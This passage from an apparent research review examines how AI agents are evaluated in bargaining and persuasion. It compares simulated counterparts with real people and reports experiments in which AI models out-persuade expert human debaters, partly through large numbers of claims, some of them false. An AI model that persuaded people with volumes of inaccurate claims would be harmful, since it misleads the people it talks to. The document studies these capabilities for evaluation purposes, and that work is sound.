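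The partial correlation also depends on the general measure used. Voters' preferences reflect style and helpfulness as well as reasoning, so the ability that the two sets of games share, and that these preferences miss, could be reasoning, which a harder exam might capture. If such an exam correlated with both sets of games at 0.95, the partial correlation would fall to 0.49. Agreement between the original and new games is also weaker among the five strongest models, where buyers most need it, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

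GENSTRAT shows that strength carries over to new games, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of counterpart, because no people took part. Its closest test of this was a trial in which three models played against fixed strategies that language models had written as programs. Higher-rated models won more against these too, by about 0.92 chips for each chip of rating, with a wide interval from 0.24 to 1.58.

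In the main tournament, each match was a single deal against an unknown opponent, which left little room for reading the other player. Written reasoning about the opponent was not associated with better results, even in games where the opponent's habits mattered most. In one small game, Astra worked out the equilibrium strategy, which includes some bluffing, but Llama called every time and Astra lost six chips per bluff. Astra finished well below average in that game despite ranking first overall.

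## Simulated counterparts compared with people

GENSTRAT's entrants faced only other models and fixed programs. To get closer to real use, many tests of customer service, negotiation and persuasion use simulated counterparts, which are language models or programs that stand in for people. They are cheap and can repeat the same conversation thousands of times. But if they respond differently from people, they can distort an agent's score or reverse a ranking, as in the invented example of dividing 100.

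### Customer service

The most direct comparisons use τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. For example, a customer wants to change a flight, and the agent has to do it through the airline's database without breaking the airline's rules. The run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Like a negotiator, the agent has to get information from its counterpart and recover from misunderstandings, though it has no opponent to beat.

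A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 in both cases, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with the four models trained specially to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, because these models did not behave much like people either.

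Simulated customers are easier to serve, perhaps because an agent rarely has to ask them for missing details or calm them down. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. A person might open by asking for help with a return and giving a first name, while simulators often supplied a full name, email address, order number and date at once. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary these habits one at a time, so they haven't shown how much each contributes to the higher success rates.

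In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulation underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. To choose tasks of varying difficulty, they ran the benchmark's retail tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. When American participants played the customer, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never completed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The gap between simulated and human results averaged 15.1 percentage points over the six levels.

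The first of these errors is probably smaller than it looks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail five runs in a row with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%, so some of the tasks graded as impossible were merely hard. Luck explains the shortfall at 60% less well. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks in simulation, so chance is more likely to have lowered a score of 60% than raised it. But with only three tasks at each level, one odd task could account for either result.

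The two studies are compatible. Simulation can't overstate success on tasks where the simulated success rate is zero, and a third of the tasks Seshadri and colleagues chose had simulated rates of 0% or 20%. The full benchmark has a larger share of easier tasks, which leaves more room for overestimates.

The agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. There is also no single human success rate for a simulator to match, because the rate differed by dialect. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for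 the second.

The results with people also have weaknesses. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 90 failed conversations, 45 with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. But the participants were acting out written instructions, and they would probably have known their own orders better, so agents may do better with real customers. The automatic score is also a doubtful measure of success. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether their task had succeeded. Participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and they judged a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

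Each study tested only one agent with people. The results are therefore evidence on whether simulated customers score an agent about as highly as real people do, but not on whether they rank different agents in the right order.

### Bargaining

How readily models agree in bargaining depends heavily on the set-up. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models bargain over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. The seller made a product for 30 a unit and the buyer resold it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. They alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Nine models each bargained with copies of themselves, 2,160 times in all, and 98.9% of the negotiations ended in agreement.

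Those deals captured 95.4% of the surplus that a perfect contract would have created. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game's equilibrium, and Liang and Xu also calculated what the deals were worth if delay is costly. A party with discount factor $\delta$ that earns a profit of $\pi$ in round $\tau$ then receives

$$U = \delta^{\tau-1}\pi.$$

With a discount factor of $\delta = 0.9$, a deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value, and with $\delta = 0.4$ it keeps 16%. After discounting, the models captured 66.2% of the possible surplus. They lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay alone, depending on the discount factors. This loss arises partly because the discount counts each round as a delay, even though a round between two models takes seconds. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test.

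No people took part, so the study can't show that 98.9% is too high, but some of the models it tested were poor stand-ins for a competent trader. Models in the weakest of the three tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although they were instructed to refuse such offers. Models in the strongest tier never did. An agent tested against a weak model could therefore earn a high score from offers that a firm's buyer would turn down.

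Strong models can also be easy to bargain against. When the leading models of three developers bargained with each other, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. A test that used Qwen3-Max as the seller would tend to overstate every buyer's bargaining ability.

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, got almost the opposite result. Across four model families, 314 of 315 simulated negotiations ended without agreement. In each one, five agents, such as a regulator, a bank and a public-interest group, negotiated over a regulation for up to fifteen turns. On each turn, one agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave, and gave a short reason. The regulator would decide whatever remained unsettled.

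Andric distinguishes between using a language model as a solver, which finds the best move, and as a sampler, which behaves as a range of real people might, including by conceding late or accepting a mediocre deal. Developers improve models mainly as solvers. Turning on a model's reasoning mode produced no agreements in 135 runs, but it could make the talks look more realistic. In a scenario about electricity rationing, agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened their positions in 93% of runs, and no two runs followed the same path. All 15 runs still ended without a deal, a problem that checking only for varied conversations would have missed.

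Two results weaken the argument that holding out made sense because an agent lost nothing by leaving the decision to the regulator. Simple hand-written programs that followed textbook concession strategies reached agreement in most runs under the same rules, and so did the models once they kept private notes on concessions and open issues. With notes, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2 reached agreement in 84 of 90 runs. Giving them the same notes ready-made had no effect.

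Simulated negotiations that almost always end in agreement, or almost always in deadlock, differ from the human record, though Andric had no human data for these scenarios. Andric cites research finding that people reject about 16% of offers in ultimatum games, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse. Negotiated rulemaking in the United States, which these scenarios are based on, reaches full consensus in about a third of cases. A language model simulating a person may therefore agree too often in a two-party sale and too rarely in a regulatory dispute, so a correction worked out in one setting may not hold in the other.

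### Changing a simulated mind

A persuasion test needs a persuadee, the person or simulated person whose belief the persuader tries to change. Most studies record the persuadee's belief only before and after the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a platform that also records it during the conversation. People first rate their belief in a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 argues for the claim if the rating is 50 or below and against it otherwise. The person rates the claim again after each of GPT-5's messages, of which there are usually four.

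GPT-5 changed people's ratings significantly more than it did in control conversations on unrelated topics, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The traces from 84 people fell into two groups. In one, 44 people moved about 4 points on average. In the other, 40 people moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The overall average of roughly 23 points describes neither group well. (The method Moore and colleagues used to sort the traces will divide any data into groups, so this isn't proof of two types of people.)

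They then compared three simulated persuadees. The first was an ordinary language model told which belief to start with. The second was also told how the claim relates to other beliefs, for instance that social media seem more harmful to someone who thinks short videos reduce attention. The third used those relations to calculate each change of belief in a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for every belief and rules for how a change in one affects the others. For this third version, a language model split each of the persuader's messages into points and scored their direction, relevance and style. The network updated its probabilities from these scores, and the language model wrote a reply that fit them.

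One test compared GPT-5 with a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. On average, the bad persuader moved the plain simulator's belief 7.6 points more than GPT-5 did, and the second simulator's 9.8 points more. It moved the Bayesian simulator's belief 6.9 points less than GPT-5 did. On a claim about internet censorship, the plain simulator's belief moved 89 points after the repeated assertion and less than one point after GPT-5's arguments, from the same starting belief.

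The plain simulators could also be much easier to move in one direction than the other. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the second plain simulator moved 92 points when GPT-5 argued in favour. When it started at the opposite extreme and GPT-5 argued against, it did not move. The average gap in movement between matched arguments for and against was 8 points for the Bayesian simulator, 15 for the first plain simulator and 24 for the second.

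These differences changed the ranking of persuaders. Moore and colleagues tested five current models and the bad persuader on 27 claims, with 405 conversations for each pairing of persuader and simulator. The bad persuader, a program that repeats one sentence, came second of six with the plain simulator, first with the second simulator and last with the Bayesian one. An arena built on either of the simpler simulators would therefore have ranked it above most or all of the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much less persuasive with the Bayesian simulator than with the other two.

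The Bayesian ranking looks more sensible, but no one has checked it against people. Human participants faced only one persuader, GPT-5, so even the bad persuader's last place is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

The other evidence for the Bayesian simulator is mixed. GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations looked, giving the Bayesian simulator 81 out of 100, real people 80, and the simpler simulators about 64. A language model is a questionable judge of this, because Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated their agent as far more human-like than the people who had talked to it did. Moore and colleagues also compared each simulator's final beliefs, after conversations about one claim, with those of people who had started from similar beliefs, and the simulators barely differed. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian simulator and 0.145 for each of the others, compared with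 0.151 for predicting one person's beliefs from another's.

### Judging the same arguments

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares how models and people respond to individual arguments. It uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models took the role of the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

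Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Half the replies had succeeded, so here kappa equals $1 - 2e$, where $e$ is the share of wrong judgments. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, so it was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The worst, GPT-4o mini, had a kappa of 0.079 and was right 54% of the time.

The models erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade people, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 60% of those that had worked. All eight models became harder to persuade when told to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, and Gemini went from too receptive to too resistant.

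Such errors did not affect all arguments equally. People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. Confident language made replies more persuasive to people but had no reliable effect on the models. A persuader trained or ranked against these models could score well by echoing the other side's words. Checking one simulator against another might not expose the problem, because the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people.

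However, the low kappas make the models look less suitable than they are. The models had only one post from each poster to work from, and Chen and colleagues did not test how well another person would have guessed. The PersuasionTrace comparison suggests that even among people with similar starting beliefs, one person's response is a poor predictor of another's. Forum users may also have been persuaded by a reply without marking it. The difference between the kinds of argument that models and people prefer is a more serious problem, because an arena needs to predict which persuaders work better on average, not how each individual responds.

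### A bot that was harder to persuade than people

Repeating a slogan can't persuade a program with fixed rules, but a test against such a program can miss a persuader's strengths. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, against such a program and then against people. The persuader and the target discussed three proposals, for instance on AI policy, each of which affected three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader knew all nine effects, but the target did not know four of them. The target would switch to the persuader's proposal if it learned two particular effects, but would prefer a different proposal if it learned all of them, so a persuader who listed every effect would fail.

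The program, which the researchers call a rational bot, always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned preferences and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The persuader could see the target's preferences and knowledge in half the games and had to ask about them in the rest. The researchers then replaced the bot with people who had assigned preferences, and finally with people who used their own. Human persuaders played every version too. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

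| Persuader | Target's preferences and knowledge | Rational bot | People with assigned preferences | People with their own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Hidden | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Human | Hidden | 29% | 34% | 37% |
| o3 | Visible | 65% | 66% | 94% |
| Human | Visible | 22% | 35% | 54% |

In the hidden games, where o3 had to ask for information, it did no better with the bot than random disclosure and much worse than human persuaders. With role-playing people, it succeeded about half the time and slightly outperformed the human persuaders, though the difference was not statistically significant. Testing o3 only with the bot would have understated its success rate with people by a factor of eight.

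The researchers also applied the bot's decision rule to o3's conversations with the role-players. The bot would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of them, so the difference comes from the targets rather than from better play by o3. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first choice, whereas people often accepted the persuader's. Gullibility alone doesn't explain the difference, because in 19% of games, across both kinds of persuader, the person's choice was better for them than the bot's would have been, and it was almost never worse. People also volunteered what they cared about, so o3 could succeed while asking fewer than one question every two games.

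The human samples were small, with 18 to 62 games behind each figure. The researchers also excluded 182 of the 413 role-playing games because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned preferences. But the gap between 6% and 51% is too large for sampling error to explain, so failing to persuade a scripted target is weak evidence that a model can't persuade people. As intended, the bot isolated the skill of finding out what someone knows and wants and planning around it, but a model can persuade people without that skill.

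### Improving simulated counterparts

More capable models don't reliably simulate people better. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people in behaviour, outcomes and ratings. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's models, those ranked higher on a general leaderboard did not consistently score higher.

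Instructing simulators to act more like people has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling simulators to be less polite, which brought results closer to those of the groups the simulators had matched worst.

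Researchers can read a scripted counterpart's rules and run it again unchanged. Scripted counterparts suit comparisons of a specific skill, such as making concessions or asking useful questions. But a script contains only the reactions its author thought of, as the rational bot showed, so testing against one can't establish how often an agent would succeed with people.

Human data can expose a bad simulator or help to correct it. Andric proposes rejecting any simulator whose negotiations almost all end the same way, even when there is no matching human data. If all 15 runs fail, the true failure rate is at least 80% with 95% confidence, and Andric considers a rate near 100% implausible for people. The same rule excludes a simulator that always compromises. Where human conversations exist, Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set to improve the simulator and a separate set to test it. The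 test set should also include agents absent from the first set, because a simulator adjusted until it reacts to GPT-5 as people do may still react wrongly to a persuader with a different style.

The remaining option is to check a sample of results with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks from every domain, both easy and hard, and reporting whether the ranking holds. How many conversations this takes depends on how close the agents are. If two agents succeed with people at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

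$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent conversations for each agent. For success rates of 70% and 50%, that is about 90 each. For 70% and 64%, it is about 960 each, more than the total number of conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected with people. A modest human sample can thus reveal that a simulator has badly misjudged an agent, but it will rarely settle the order of two agents that are close together.

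## Negotiation studies that put models against people

Researchers can compare results directly when they run the same negotiation exercise among models and with people. PieArena, which Zhu and colleagues built from business-school exercises, allows this comparison for one exercise and one model, GPT-5.

### The PieArena ranking

Zhu and colleagues began with 326 models and dropped those that couldn't manage a basic negotiation. One screening case was a site sale with no possible deal, because the buyer wanted free use of the site and the seller would sell only if its current use continued. Of the 232 models that ran reliably, 83 failed to walk away at least once in six attempts. After further screening and the addition of some newer models, the final set had 13 models, all from 2025.

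The ranking uses three exercises:

- In Service Quote, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job.
- In IP License, an inventor and a firm agree on an upfront payment and a bonus that is due only if a regulator approves the invention. The inventor is more optimistic about approval. If the firm puts the chance at 10% and the inventor at 60% (invented figures), a bonus of \$1 million costs the firm \$100,000 in expectation and is worth \$600,000 to the inventor, so both can gain by shifting money into the bonus.
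- In Hire Talent, a recruiter and a candidate settle seven issues, such as salary, start date and location. They value the issues differently, so each can give way on what matters less to them.

The parties have six rounds to agree, and each gets its BATNA if they fail. Every pair of models plays each exercise twelve times, swapping roles and taking turns to speak first. If models $i$ and $j$ have skills $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the expected share of the surplus for $i$ is

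$$E[\text{share}_i] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+\gamma x+\phi_s)}}.$$

Here $x$ is 1 if $i$ speaks first and −1 if not, $\gamma$ is the effect of speaking first, and $\phi_s$ is the advantage of $i$'s role in exercise $s$. Speaking first was a slight handicap, with the first speaker getting a share of about 47% against an equally rated opponent. GPT-5 ranked first. With order and role balanced, its rating implies a share of 52% against second-placed Grok 4.1 Fast and 64% against last-placed ERNIE 4.5.

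The overall ranking hides large differences between the exercises. These are the places of five of the models among the 13:

| Model | Overall | Hire Talent | IP License | Service Quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

The 13 models' rankings in Hire Talent and Service Quote have a correlation of −0.10. With so few models, a moderate positive relationship is still possible, but the differences between models within each exercise are too large to be mostly noise. If the two rankings are unrelated, at most one of them can closely predict any single real-world negotiating skill. A firm that wants an agent to haggle over prices should therefore use the haggling results rather than the overall rank.

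The ranking also depends on the software around the model. In what Zhu and colleagues call pro mode, a model writes private notes before each message, first on what each side has offered and seems to want, then on its plan for the next move. With these notes, GPT-5 rose from third to first in Hire Talent, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to eighth.

### GPT-5 against students

The human counterparts were students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. Most were studying for an MBA or another business degree. They knew they were negotiating with an AI.

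In the first exercise, Main Street, the students sold a small property to GPT-5. The buyer's highest acceptable price was \$200,000 above the seller's lowest, which left a surplus of that amount to divide. Of 89 negotiations, 82 ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues analysed 68 of these, chosen to balance who spoke first and whether GPT-5 used pro mode. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus (95% interval about 56% to 65%). It took 62.4% in pro mode and 58.1% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the failed negotiations are included, GPT-5 took roughly 56% of the available surplus, the students took 37%, and the rest was lost.

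The study does not establish that GPT-5 haggles better than trained students, because the students always played the seller and the study has no negotiations between students to show how a buyer normally does. Roles can matter a great deal in such exercises. In Service Quote, the ratings imply that one role gets about 62% of the surplus when the players are equally skilled. Main Street may not have the same imbalance, but an advantage of that size for buyers would explain the whole result.

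The second human exercise, Hire Talent, avoids this problem because students played both roles equally often. They did it as a final assignment, right after a lesson on negotiating over several issues at once. GPT-5 always used pro mode. Of 55 negotiations, 51 ended in a deal, and in a balanced set of 40 deals GPT-5 took 46.2% of the surplus. The interval runs from about 37% to 56%, so either side may have had an advantage. The recent lesson may explain why the students did better here than in Main Street, but the change of exercise or role may also explain it.

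In the first version of their paper, dated February 2026, Zhu and colleagues described the results as "AGI-level performance" and wrote that several models match or exceed top business students, although only GPT-5 had negotiated with any. In a later appendix, they interpret the Hire Talent result more cautiously, only as "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference". With 40 deals, the study had an 85% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation and could easily have missed a smaller one.

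It is also debatable whether the students are a fair stand-in for professionals. Their payoff did not depend on how good a deal they got, and anyone who completed a deal could enter a \$200 lottery, which if anything encouraged them to settle. Zhu and colleagues reply that earlier research found little effect of financial incentives on average bargaining behaviour, and that in another study professionals did not significantly outperform trained students. The students also had to write up their own performance for the course, which gave them some reason to try.

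### One exercise on both sides

Hire Talent appears in both the arena and the human study, and it is the only exercise that allows performance levels in the two to be compared. GPT-5 in pro mode ranked first among the models, and its rating implies an average share of about 62% against the other twelve. Against students its share was 46%, and even the top of the interval, 56%, is below the arena figure. GPT-5's advantage over other models therefore did not carry over to these students.

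The same result can be used to place people on the arena's relative scale. If students fit on that scale, their rating is the one that predicts a 46.2% share for GPT-5. That rating is higher than those of all 13 models, although the uncertainty in GPT-5's share alone would allow any rank from first to sixth. The ratings then predict that, with similar students, GPT-5.2 would take about 27% of the surplus and o4-mini about 16%.

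These predictions could easily be wrong, because one model might do worse against students than against GPT-5 while another does better. Only GPT-5 negotiated with people, so PieArena can't test whether models rank the same against people as they do against other models.

Such a test would be practical if the models differ enough. The shares in the student negotiations had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With that much variation, it would take about 36 negotiations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted 20-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose predicted shares differ by little more than one point, it would take roughly 9,000 per model. Forty negotiations for each of the 13 models would total 520, compared with the 144 that Zhu and colleagues collected. That would be enough to detect a strong overall correlation, but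 not to rank the top models.

### Joint value from pairs of students and pairs of models

Zhu and colleagues also compared how much value negotiators create together. In SnyderMed, another hiring exercise, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the maximum joint surplus. Three models paired with copies of themselves did significantly better: GPT-5 (96.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (95.3%) and Grok 4 (94.3%). Six did significantly worse, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (75.4%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%). Yet without pro mode, Claude ranked first in Hire Talent, so a model can evidently be good at claiming value from others while missing much of the value available to both sides.

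In pro mode, none of the models did significantly worse than the students. Zhu and colleagues say pro mode sets a floor under performance. However, their averages leave out negotiations without a verified agreement, and pro mode made these more common for some models. Grok 3's average rose from 85.4% to 96.2%, but its agreements fell from 19 to 15 out of 20. If failures count as zero, pro mode lowers Grok 3's average from 81% to 72% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75% to 52%. Some failures may be clerical, since an agreement counts only if both sides report identical terms, but a business would still have to deal with the consequences.

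The comparison is also weak evidence about mixed pairs, because two copies of a model, like the self-play cooks, share habits that may help them find good trades. Pairs of a student and GPT-5 averaged 51,070 points of joint surplus in Hire Talent, but no student pairs did that exercise, so we can't tell whether the mixed pairs did better or worse than two students would have.

### Similar totals from different behaviour

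*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why matching a human group's total is weak evidence of human-like bargaining. In the study, 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth \$0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between \$0.10 and \$1.00 for every other colour. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each made three proposals per game. Each person played two games and received the gain from one of them as a cash bonus.

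The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of three identical agents. Each group used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 2024 models) or a Bayesian program written for this game, which estimated the other players' values from the trades they accepted and refused. Each group's score was its total gain as a percentage of the most it could have gained without leaving anyone worse off.

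In the three-colour version, people scored 59% and GPT-4o scored 62%, so on totals alone GPT-4o looks like a good substitute for a person. Across the two-, three- and four-colour versions, the Bayesian agents scored 74% to 80% and Gemini scored 42% to 45%.

People, GPT-4o and the Bayesian agents made quite different trades. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested. GPT-4o often offered more than it requested, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. It also committed chips early and then couldn't take better trades later. The Bayesian agents usually requested more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

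A group's total gain can't show that an agent is too generous, because whatever the agent gives up in price goes to another member of the same group. Suppose players A and B both value green chips at \$0.50, but A values blue chips at \$0.20 and B values them at \$0.90. If A gives one blue chip for one green chip, A gains \$0.30 and B gains \$0.40. If A gives three blue chips for one green chip, A loses \$0.10 and B gains \$2.20. The second trade is worse for A, yet the group's gain rises from \$0.70 to \$2.10.

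GPT-4o loses little by being generous to copies of itself, because they are generous in return. With people who aren't, it could end up with much less than its own group's results suggest, and Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding counterparts could exploit it. The Bayesian agents might also lose their lead when trading with people. Their strategy assumes that others accept any trade that benefits them, which is true of their copies, but people may refuse a profitable trade that looks unfair. Qian and colleagues never mixed people, models and programs in one game, so their study shows how each behaves among its own kind, but not which would do best with people.

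### When people know they face an AI

People may also behave differently because they believe the other side is an AI. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested this in a laboratory game in which two players divide 100 points. Player 1 makes an offer. Player 2 can refuse it and make a counter-offer, and Player 1 can refuse that and make a final offer. With each offer after the first, Player 1's points fall to 60% of their previous value and Player 2's fall to 40%.

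Working backwards gives the solution for players who care only about points. At the last stage, Player 1 can claim almost all 100 points, because refusing would leave Player 2 with nothing. At the second stage, Player 2 must therefore offer 60 and can keep 40. Those 40 points are worth only $0.4 \times 40 = 16$ at the start, so Player 1 should open by offering 16 and keeping 84. Earlier experiments with this game found that people don't follow this solution closely and seem to care about fairness.

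Fu and colleagues had participants play ten rounds with another person, a GPT-based agent, or a GPT-based agent whose earnings could go to another participant. People offered more to human opponents than to the AI, and giving the AI a human beneficiary did not significantly increase their offers. They were about as willing to accept unfair offers from the AI as from a person, but significantly more willing when another participant might benefit from the AI's earnings.

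In an experiment like this, the AI carries a different label from a person and may also play differently. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of the label by using only human players. They analysed 2,234 people in groups of three who divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Players saw each opponent labelled as human or AI, but did not know how they themselves were labelled to the others.

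In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled as human. The gap began with the opening offers. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent with each label offered an average of 3.3 points to the one labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI. Players labelled as AI were included in 83.5% of final deals, compared with 88.2% for those labelled as human, but exclusion accounted for only about 29% of the earnings gap. The rest came from worse terms in the deals they did join, even when all three players agreed. There was little sign that the gap changed over the ten rounds with the same partners.

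Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI was acting on behalf of a person, and this made little difference. The gap was £0.148 per round for those groups and £0.160 when the AI was described as independent. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that a human beneficiary affected which offers people accepted from the AI, but not how much they offered it. Godazgar and colleagues likewise found lower opening offers to the AI under both descriptions. A company that sends an AI to negotiate for it may therefore not get better offers by pointing out that a person benefits.

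An arena containing only models can't measure these reactions. Researchers could tell a model that its opponent is an AI, but its response would be a simulation that still needed checking against real people. The students who faced GPT-5 knew it was an AI, so its results of 60.3% and 46.2% may reflect that knowledge as well as its negotiating skill. It might get different results if people took it for a person.

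A penalty that reduced every model's share by the same proportion would affect level agreement and threshold claims but not the models' ranking. The ranking would change if people penalised some negotiating styles more than others. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and others in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person. If that reaction is common, a model that makes lopsided demands would lose more deals by being recognised as an AI than a generous model would. Fu and colleagues' own participants showed no significant difference of this kind, so the evidence is divided on the reaction most likely to change the ranking.

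## Persuasion experiments on people

Researchers have tested AI persuasion on many more people than AI bargaining, and have measured it in more ways. A persuasion arena usually ranks models by how far a simulated persuadee's stated belief moves during a conversation. Experiments with people measure the same shift, but some also record what persuadees believe months later, whether they sign a petition or give away money, and how often the persuader manipulates them. These results often diverge, so an arena that predicted one of them well could predict the others poorly.

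### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 text conversations, and registered their main analyses before collecting data. In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their persuader was a human or an AI. The effects below are average shifts in points, compared with a control group who chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

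| Persuaders | Effect (95% interval) | Hourly pay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | £12 | None |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | £140 | 7 days' notice of the issues |
| 87 laypeople selected by a tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice |
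| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | £30 | About 16 hours' paid preparation and 7 hours' practice in total |

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were told to persuade with information. They moved people by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

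Coaching did little to close the gap. The returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

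Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

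The constrained AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups and conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have persuaded people too. These are correlations, and the constraint changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show exactly what made the AI's messages persuasive.

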